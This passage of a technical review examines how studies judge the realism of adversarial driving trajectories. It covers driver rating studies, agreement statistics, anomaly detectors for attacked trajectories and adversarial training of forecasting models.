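Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Particles to Perils*, had drivers rate the movement of vehicles more directly. Their method, PtoP, chooses dangerous starting positions for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and another program controls them during the simulation. They selected 12 videos at random from their recorded runs, which is better than hand-picking examples. They recruited 30 experienced drivers through the online platform Prolific and asked them, "How realistic are the surrounding vehicles' trajectories in this video?" The answers ranged from "very unrealistic" to "very realistic".

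Every video had a median rating above the neutral midpoint of 3, and only one had a mean below it. Participants had to explain any score below neutral, and these comments may be the most useful part of the study. One participant doubted that the events in video 3, where two vehicles change lane at the same moment and collide, would happen in the real world. Another complained that the vehicles in video 12 kept changing lanes. Acceleration statistics would not show that there were too many lane changes, because each one could have had ordinary accelerations.

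As a measure of agreement, Liang and colleagues report a weighted Fleiss' kappa of 0.714, which they describe as substantial. Kappa compares the observed agreement between raters, $P_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $P_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The weighted version counts ratings that are close to each other as partial agreement. With linear weights on a five-point scale, ratings of 4 and 5 count as 75% agreement, and ratings of 1 and 5 count as none. If chance alone produced 70% agreement, a kappa of 0.714 would correspond to an observed agreement of about 91%.

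High agreement shows that the drivers used the scale in similar ways. But they didn't rate any recordings of real traffic, so the agreement doesn't show how much the videos differ from it.

### Real, generated and default behaviour

Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) used the strongest design of the group in *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*. They trained simulated vehicles and pedestrians to avoid each other, first on 336 recorded conflicts and then in the CARLA driving simulator. For the rating study, they made three videos of each of four scenarios, one with CARLA's default controller, one with the trained model, and one replaying real trajectories in the simulator. All 12 videos had the same bird's-eye view and no labels, so raters could not recognise the real trajectories by picture quality. Each participant saw the videos in a different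 random order.

The 51 participants had backgrounds in transport engineering or a related field. They rated how realistically each interaction reflected real-world behaviour, from 1 to 5. The default controller's videos averaged between 2.29 and 2.57, and the trained model's between 3.96 and 4.08. The best real video averaged 4.37. After excluding seven raters, Pu and colleagues found these differences:

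| Comparison | Mean difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Default controller minus real | −1.63 | −2.00 to −1.27 |
| Default controller minus trained model | −1.62 | −1.97 to −1.27 |
| Trained model minus real | −0.01 | −0.18 to 0.16 |

A small, non-significant difference doesn't prove that two things are equal, since a study with few raters would also find a non-significant difference. Pu and colleagues therefore ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin in either direction. Their margin of half a point is generous, at almost a third of the gap between the default controller and real behaviour. However, the result would also hold with a margin of 0.2, because the confidence interval fits within it.

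Behaviour in the real videos scored about 4.0 on average in this study, well below the 4.765 that drivers gave ScenGE's scenarios for plausibility. ScenGE's road users are unlikely to behave more realistically than real ones. The two studies used different raters, videos and questions, so scores should be compared only within a study.

The seven exclusions deserve some caution because Pu and colleagues based them on the ratings themselves. Six of the excluded people had given high scores to nearly everything, and one had given very low and erratic scores. Someone who rates every video highly may be inattentive or unable to tell the default controller from a real driver. Removing such people widens the gap between the default controller and the other two sources. It probably doesn't favour the finding that the trained model matches real behaviour, since people who rate everything alike would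 have pulled the difference between those two towards zero. An exclusion rule fixed before the study would have avoided this concern.

The result is also based on only four scenarios, while the full dataset contains over 198,000 episodes. Adding raters would make the average for those four more precise, but drivers would need to rate more scenarios to establish whether the rest of the dataset is equally realistic.

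### How far one rater can be trusted

Pu and colleagues measure agreement by an intraclass correlation. Their value of 0.763 is not comparable to the kappa of 0.714, because the kappa describes agreement between individual raters, whereas this version of the intraclass correlation describes the reliability of the average over all the raters. An average is much more reliable than a single rater's score. In *Development of a Performance Monitoring Instrument for Rating Explosives Search Dog Performance*, for example, ratings of one behaviour had a reliability of 0.752 when averaged over the panel but only 0.168 for a single rater.

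If $r_k$ is the reliability of an average over $k$ raters, the reliability of one rater is

$$r_1 = \frac{r_k}{k-(k-1)\,r_k}.$$

With $r_k$ = 0.763 and 44 raters, the reliability of a single rater's scores is 0.763/(44 − 43 × 0.763), or about 0.07. Taken literally, this would mean that an individual's scores are almost entirely noise.

The average scores contradict this. Four videos averaged about 2.4 and the other eight about 4.0, and that difference alone gives a variance of about 0.6 between videos. If that were only 7% of the total variance, the total would be almost 9, but ratings between 1 and 5 can't have a variance above 4. The published coefficient must therefore be wrong or measure something other than the reliability of the videos' average scores. The raters probably agreed better than it suggests, because they clearly separated the default controller from the other two sources.

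Studies of driver ratings should report how much individual drivers agree, as well as how reliable their average rating is. Agreement between drivers matters most for altered trajectories, because strong disagreement about whether a car is turning may mean that its behaviour is ambiguous.

### Realistic driving and unchanged driving

All the studies with rating scales asked how realistic or plausible the road users' behaviour was. That question suits generated conflicts, but it is the wrong one for a small perturbation of a recorded path, because the perturbed driving can be realistic and still differ from the recorded behaviour.

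Pu and colleagues started the trained model from the same initial conditions as the real interactions, so each real video had a generated counterpart. These pairs were close to what is needed to test whether behaviour changed, but participants rated the videos one at a time and never had to say whether two of them showed the same behaviour. The pedestrian might wait in one video and cross first in its counterpart, and both could deserve a rating of 4.

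Related work has long lacked a direct measure. *Uncovering variability in human driving behavior* (2022) proposes a way to find similar traffic scenes in large datasets, and notes that there is no measure of how similar two scenes seem to a human.

Researchers studying other kinds of movement have asked people to judge similarity directly. *GEO-BLEU* (2021) introduces a similarity measure for sequences of locations. To test it, the researchers ranked 500 pairs of generated and actual trajectories by each of three measures. They then showed people one pair from the top 20 of a ranking and one from the bottom 20, and asked in which pair the two trajectories looked more alike. Ten people judged each of the 400 possible combinations per measure, making 12,000 judgements in total. The new measure agreed with these judgements better than a normalised version of time warping did.

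Comparing the top of a ranking with the bottom is a fairly easy test, since any sensible measure should get most of those cases right. Altered driving paths would mostly fall in the middle. The study also shows that the wording of the question matters a lot, because some answers were so odd that the researchers suspected the annotators had misunderstood "similarity". In driving, the word could refer to shape, position, speed or purpose, so it would be better to ask what the driver is doing.

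### Using inspection and numbers together

Visual inspection is a good way to find problems that nobody thought to measure, such as vehicles that change lanes too often. Researchers can then measure them in every scenario. Liang and colleagues, for instance, could count lane changes per minute across all their runs to see how unusual video 12 was.

Numerical measures are better for covering large collections and for checking things that people can't judge by eye. The drivers who watched SafeGen's videos found them plausible. But across its 850 scenarios, *SafeGen* reports that avoiding the collision would typically have required braking at 15 to 20 m/s², about twice what a car can achieve on a dry road. Many of the crashes were therefore unavoidable by the time the danger became clear, which matters when judging the tested software but doesn't show up in realism ratings.

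*CriticalScenes* (2026), which generates dangerous encounters inside reconstructed street scenes, uses visual inspection as part of a filter. The method attempted 1,060 interactions and found a feasible threatening path for 979. It kept 259 of these for variety, and geometric checks, perceptual checks and visual inspection together reduced them to 188. People can look through 259 scenes in a day or two. If a study filters its scenarios this way and then has drivers rate those that remain, the ratings reflect both the generator and the filter, so readers need the rejection rate, here 27%, to judge the generator.

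A paper could plot a random sample of cases, to indicate what its own attack normally does, and the cases where that attack scores worst on each measure. Drawing the random sample before anyone has looked at the results prevents researchers from picking favourable cases. Removing the names of the attacks and having people outside the team judge the plots would also help, since researchers who know which path is theirs may judge it more favourably.

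### Asking drivers whether the behaviour changed

A direct study would show drivers an original trajectory and its altered version and ask whether the driver is doing the same thing in both. It could use the 150 nuScenes validation scenes and attack each with three methods (the search method, Opt-init and Opt-end), which would give 450 pairs.

The study would also need pairs with a known answer. In 75 of them, both clips could show the same recording. In another 75, the researchers could change the manoeuvre while keeping the car within a metre of its original position, as with the car that begins to turn at the junction. This would bring the total to 600 pairs. If ten drivers rated each pair and each driver rated 60 pairs, 100 drivers would be enough. They would make half as many judgements as the GEO-BLEU study collected.

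Drivers would see each pair as two short animations on the same map, with the lanes and neighbouring vehicles visible but the forecasts and attack names hidden. The altered clip would appear on the left or right at random. No driver would see the same recording twice, because someone who had seen it under one attack might recognise it under another. A practice round with clear examples would reduce the confusion reported in GEO-BLEU.

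Drivers would first choose what each car is doing from a list of options such as keeping its lane, turning, stopping or waiting, and then say whether the behaviour is the same. They should be able to answer "can't tell", because two seconds of movement is very little to judge from. If most of them can't tell what the original driver is doing, there is no clear behaviour for the attack to preserve.

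The pairs with known answers make it possible to correct for mistakes. Let $f$ be the share of identical pairs that drivers call different, $d$ the share of deliberate changes that they notice, and $o$ the share of attacked pairs that they call different. The estimated share of attacks that change the behaviour is then

$$p = \frac{o-f}{d-f}.$$

If drivers call 20% of the attacked pairs, 8% of the identical pairs and 88% of the deliberately changed pairs different, the estimated share of attacked pairs that really differ is (0.20 − 0.08)/(0.88 − 0.08), or 15%. This assumes that the attacks' changes are as easy to notice as the deliberate ones, which may not be true. Even without the correction, a rate of about 10% measured on 150 scenes per attack would be uncertain by roughly five percentage points either way.

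The left-turn recordings could show how much ordinary variation drivers accept, which identical clips can't. If drivers often say that two ordinary turns by the same person are different, they are reacting to details finer than the manoeuvre itself, and the question needs rewording.

A second part of the study could test whether the recorded future still fits the altered history. Drivers would see one followed by the other, with the altered history first, and say whether a driver would plausibly continue like that. Scenes where most of them say no should not count towards the forecast error.

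The verdicts could also be used to test the computed measures, especially on pairs for which the measures disagree. *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (2023), a study of robots that assist people, used pairs of human movements with almost the same naturalness score but very different safety scores. Five novices first learned what the standard movements looked like and then judged 30 such pairs in random order. A driving study could use pairs of altered paths with the same maximum displacement but very different changes in planning sensitivity. If drivers more often see a change of behaviour in the paths with the larger sensitivity change, the measure adds information beyond distance; otherwise, researchers don't need to compute it.

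## Detection and training tests

Two indirect tests use software instead of a panel of drivers. In a detection test, a classifier tries to separate adversarial trajectories from recorded ones, which should be difficult if the adversarial ones resemble human driving. In a training test, a prediction model is trained on adversarial trajectories and then forecasts ordinary traffic. Its forecasts should be no worse than before this training. Both tests can give good or bad results for reasons unrelated to the driver's behaviour.

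### What a detector can prove

Suppose a detector flags a share $t$ of the adversarial trajectories and a share $f$ of the recorded ones. Let $P_i$ and $Q_i$ be the shares of adversarial and recorded trajectories that are of kind $i$. Then

$$t - f \le \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \lvert P_i - Q_i\rvert .$$

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Only the best possible detector reaches this limit. A detector that does well therefore proves that the two sets differ, but they may still differ when a detector does badly, because a better one might separate them.

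Inferring realism from a failed detection requires assuming that the detector uses the right features and learned from suitable examples. If detection succeeds, it shows a change of behaviour only on the assumption that the two sets of paths don't differ in some other way, such as smoothness. Behaviour can also change when the distance between the two sets is zero, for example if the drivers at the four pedestrian crossings swap manoeuvres.

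### Unsteady acceleration

Zhang and colleagues observed that their adversarial trajectories change acceleration frequently, which normal ones rarely do. This is expected, because the attack moves positions directly. They built two detectors that use this pattern. The first is a support-vector machine (SVM), a classifier that learns a boundary between two groups of examples, here from the size and direction of the acceleration. The second flags any trajectory whose variance in acceleration over time exceeds a threshold.

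They fitted both detectors, a variance rule and an SVM, to normal trajectories not used in the attack experiments and to randomly perturbed copies of them. On three-second trajectories from Apolloscape, the variance rule did better than the SVM. At the threshold they chose, it detected 88% of adversarial trajectories and wrongly flagged 27% of normal ones. The total variation distance between the two distributions is therefore at least 0.88 − 0.27 = 0.61, apart from sampling error. The SVM may have done worse because it was trained on random perturbations, while the attack's perturbations are optimised.

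Zhang and colleagues consider their trajectories natural partly because some normal ones show the same pattern and are indistinguishable from them. But the detection rates suggest that the pattern is typical of the attack and much less common among human drivers.

However, high variance is a poor indicator of the manoeuvre. A 10 cm zigzag at half-second intervals, with sideways accelerations of 1.6 and −1.6 m/s², has a variance of 2.56, although the car is still driving straight ahead. The car that begins to turn at the junction has no sideways acceleration for one second and 1.8 m/s² for the next, which gives a variance of 0.81. A threshold of 2 would therefore flag only the car that goes straight.

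One of their case studies involves a similarly smooth path. Another car is actually moving into the self-driving car's lane, and the attack delays the prediction of that lane change by 2.5 seconds. Combining trajectory smoothing with training on randomly perturbed trajectories doesn't help, because the altered path is already smooth for most of that time. A variance rule would probably miss it too.

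### Different detectors, different verdicts

Jiao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Representation for Anomaly Detection of Vehicle Trajectories*, tested several detectors on attacks generated with Zhang and colleagues' approach. Some attacks were designed to raise the average forecast error, and others to push the forecast sideways. The results below are areas under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that the detector gives a random adversarial trajectory a higher anomaly score than a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

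| Detector | Argoverse 1, average error | Argoverse 1, sideways | Argoverse 2, average error | Argoverse 2, sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on accelerations | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Reconstruction, trained on normal driving | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Contrastive learning, trained on attacks | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The third detector separates the attacks from normal driving almost perfectly, but a researcher who used only the first might conclude that the attacks look fairly human. The SVM's weak performance is surprising, because position attacks should stand out at ten samples a second. Noise in the recordings may give normal trajectories large accelerations too.

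The contrastive detector has two advantages over the SVM. It receives the map and the surrounding traffic, and it learns a representation that places normal scenes close together and attacked scenes far from them. Its performance depends partly on which kinds of attack are included in its training data. When Jiao and colleagues trained it on sideways attacks and tested it on the others, its AUC on average-error attacks fell from 0.93 to 0.89.

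Jiao and colleagues counted a path as anomalous only if it caused a large forecast error, at least 5 m on average or 1.5 m sideways. Attacks may reach these thresholds more easily in scenes that are already hard to predict, such as turns at junctions, so a detector could score well partly by recognising difficult scenes rather than altered paths. Testing it on each altered path and its original would rule this out.

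The reconstruction detector comes closest to taking the manoeuvre into account. It compresses each trajectory into a few numbers, some of which represent whether the vehicle is going straight or moving left or right, and then rebuilds the path from them. It flags the path as anomalous if the rebuilt version is a poor match. But an ordinary left turn should be easy to rebuild, even if the recorded driver went straight on. The more closely an attack imitates a different normal manoeuvre, the less likely the detector is to flag it.

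### Detecting the forecast error

Some detectors don't examine the altered path at all. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, monitor how wrong the forecasts are. Their method builds on CUSUM, a standard procedure that adds up evidence of a change over time. With $\epsilon_t$ for the forecast error at step $t$, $f$ for the distribution of ordinary errors and $g$ for that of errors after the change, the running score is

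$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{g(\epsilon_t)}{f(\epsilon_t)}\right).$$

If a prediction error is three times as likely after the change as before it, the score rises by ln 3, or about 1.1. The detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Guo and Su use one distribution of attack-free errors for easy traffic and another for difficult traffic. When their method was given the full distribution of errors under attack, it reached an AUC of 0.93 for one prediction model and 0.95 for another.

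These results are excellent for a warning system but provide almost no evidence about attack fidelity, because the detector responds to attack strength. A one-centimetre perturbation that left the driver's behaviour intact would be easy to detect if it ruined the forecast, and the detector might not distinguish it from a real change of manoeuvre.

*Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) includes a case where the driver's behaviour is abnormal by design. Its detector, which uses forecast uncertainty, flagged 211 of 230 insurance-fraud trajectories (91.7%) and 13.9% of normal ones. The 91.7% is close to the 88% for the variance rule, which mostly picks up unsteady acceleration. We therefore can't tell from the detection rate alone whether a driver has a different intention or merely a rough path.

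Attacks that alter the controls should be harder to detect from accelerations than attacks that alter positions. In their work on randomized smoothing, Schumann and colleagues chose to alter the controls partly because simple filters don't easily detect such attacks, but they report no detection rate. Researchers could usefully compare how often the same detector flags these attacks, position attacks, and recordings with random jitter of the same size. If it flagged the jittered recordings as often as the attacks, it would be reacting to roughness rather than to the attacks themselves.

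### Why training might expose a changed manoeuvre

Adversarial training could in principle be a more direct test, because it pairs each altered past with a recorded future. Researchers attack the model repeatedly while it learns and train it to forecast the recorded future anyway. This is reasonable if the alteration hasn't changed the driver's behaviour. But if the car is turning in the altered history and goes straight on in the recorded future, the model is trained to predict that turning cars go straight on.

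Suppose half of the turning histories in the training data end with a turn, and the other half are altered recordings of drivers who went straight on. A model that makes a single forecast and minimises squared error will predict the average of the two futures. In the junction example, the two futures are 17 m apart on average, so the forecast will have an ADE of about 8.5 m whichever way the car goes. The model therefore predicts real turns less accurately, which should increase its error on normal data.

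That increase measures fidelity only if the attacks being compared are equally strong and equally common in the training data, and the training procedure works equally well with both. The normal test data must also include enough of the manoeuvres that the attacks imitate. If it consists mostly of cars driving straight ahead, a model can lose the ability to predict turns without its average error rising much.

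### AdvDO's adversarial training

Cao and colleagues trained AgentFormer against Zhang and colleagues' search attack and, separately, against AdvDO's Opt-init. They then tested each version on normal data and under both attacks, with these ADEs in metres:

| Training | Normal data | Under search | Under Opt-init |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal data only | 1.83 | 2.34 | 3.39 |
| Against search | 2.69 | 2.72 | 2.81 |
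| Against Opt-init | 2.38 | 2.42 | 2.54 |

Training against the search attack raised the error on normal data by 47%, while training against Opt-init raised it by 30%. One would expect a smaller increase if AdvDO's trajectories were more realistic. But a 30% increase is still large, and if the test were valid, it would also count against AdvDO.

The errors under the two attacks suggest that the training itself went wrong. The model trained against the search attack has an error of 2.72 m under that attack, higher than the 2.34 m of the model that was never trained on it. Both retrained models also have nearly the same error with and without an attack. They may have become less sensitive to attacks by relying less on the car's history, which would make their forecasts worse in all conditions.

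The next paper by Cao and colleagues, on robust trajectory prediction, supports this explanation. It describes how adversarial training can become unstable because the attacks keep changing as the model learns. In one experiment, a model saw the top-left quarter of a handwritten digit and had to complete the rest. When the researchers added adversarial noise to that quarter during training, the model learned to ignore the quarter and drew the same digit whatever the input. Noise alone can therefore damage a model's use of its input, even if the correct answer hasn't changed.

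A revised training procedure mixed in normal data, penalised large differences between the model's internal representations of the altered and original histories, and added varied trajectories generated with a vehicle model. With these changes, AgentFormer's error on normal data rose by only 3%, even though the attacks perturbed the recorded history directly instead of through the controls. The training procedure therefore seems to affect the result far more than the choice between AdvDO and the search attack.

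The attacks also differ in strength, which complicates the comparison. Opt-init increases forecast error more, adding 1.56 m to the original model's ADE compared with 0.51 m for search. A stronger attack might disrupt training more, which makes AdvDO's smaller loss more impressive. But Opt-init also moves the car less than search does by all five curve similarity measures, and smaller input changes could be easier to learn from regardless of realism. A fair comparison would match the attacks on forecast error and displacement, and repeat the training several times. Cao and colleagues do not report the spread between training runs.

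Adding noise to a vehicle's controls keeps its path drivable, but doesn't always harm a forecasting model less than adding noise to its positions. Schumann and colleagues trained two models on roundabout recordings with one or the other kind of random noise, and averaged forecasts over noisy inputs at test time. At the lowest noise level, ADAPT's error on normal data rose from 0.537 m to 1.174 m with position noise but only to 0.647 m with control noise. For Trajectron++, control noise did more harm, raising the error from 0.116 m to 0.376 m, compared with 0.300 m for position noise. Which kind of noise appears more realistic in a training test could therefore depend on the model.

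### Better forecasts from extra data

Cao and colleagues also used AdvDO's generator for data augmentation, adding artificial examples to the training data. This reduced AgentFormer's ADE on normal data from 1.83 m to 1.69 m. That is a 7.7% reduction, although the supplement gives 9%. Rounding cannot explain the gap, since the unrounded values could give at most 8.2%. Final displacement error fell by 6.3%, from 3.81 m to 3.57 m.

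They see this as further confirmation that the trajectories have high fidelity. The result is encouraging, because badly unrealistic data would probably not have helped. However, the extra trajectories came from different objectives, such as deviating to the left or right, so they weren't the attacks whose fidelity was in question. They also report no comparison with the same amount of data from the search attack or from random perturbations, and extra variety can help a model even when some of the examples are unrealistic.

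Augmentation doesn't require the driver's behaviour to stay the same. If a generator makes a car that went straight on turn left instead, and changes its future to match, the result is a good example of a left turn. The supplement doesn't specify whether the added trajectories kept their recorded futures, so the improvement could come from realistic driving, preserved behaviour or both.

### Learning from dangerous scenarios

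Stoler and colleagues ran a related test in *RCG*, but they trained driving policies, which control the car, instead of prediction models. Each policy learned in simulation from 400 Waymo scenarios that a generator had altered to make them dangerous. GOOSE is a third generator, alongside CAT and SEAL. The tests covered normal and difficult recorded scenarios and five altered versions of the normal ones. The results are averages over four training runs.

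| Training scenarios | Success in normal traffic | Success in all tests | Crashes in all tests | Leaving the road in all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 49.8% | 36.1% | 39.0% | 24.9% |
| GOOSE | 43.5% | 31.2% | 37.9% | 30.9% |
| CAT | 50.5% | 36.8% | 28.5% | 34.7% |
| CAT with crash-based selection | 52.2% | 40.4% | 28.6% | 31.0% |
| SEAL | 54.5% | 39.8% | 31.3% | 28.9% |
| SEAL with crash-based selection | 55.5% | 42.8% | 30.7% | 26.5% |

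CAT produced the hardest scenarios for the tested cars, but training on them was hardly better than training without an adversary. Crashes fell by about ten percentage points, but road departures rose by about the same amount, possibly because the policy learned to swerve too sharply. Stoler and colleagues conclude that training on highly critical scenarios does not necessarily improve driving. Their crash-based selection made the scenarios easier and improved the resulting policies by an average of 9.2% in relative terms, or about three percentage points.

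These results give limited support to training as a test of realism. The five generators rank in the same order by success in normal traffic as by how closely their adversaries' accelerations match human driving. But the standard deviations between training runs in normal traffic range from 3.6 to 8.1 percentage points, larger than most of the gaps between neighbouring generators. The generators also differ in other ways. For example, SEAL's adversaries can react to the tested car, while CAT's follow a fixed path.

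The row without an adversary is harder to reconcile with a test that uses success after training to measure realism. Policies trained on unmodified recordings, which have by far the most realistic accelerations, did worse than those trained on four of the five sets of altered scenarios. By this test, CAT's aggressive drivers would count as more realistic than the people Waymo recorded.
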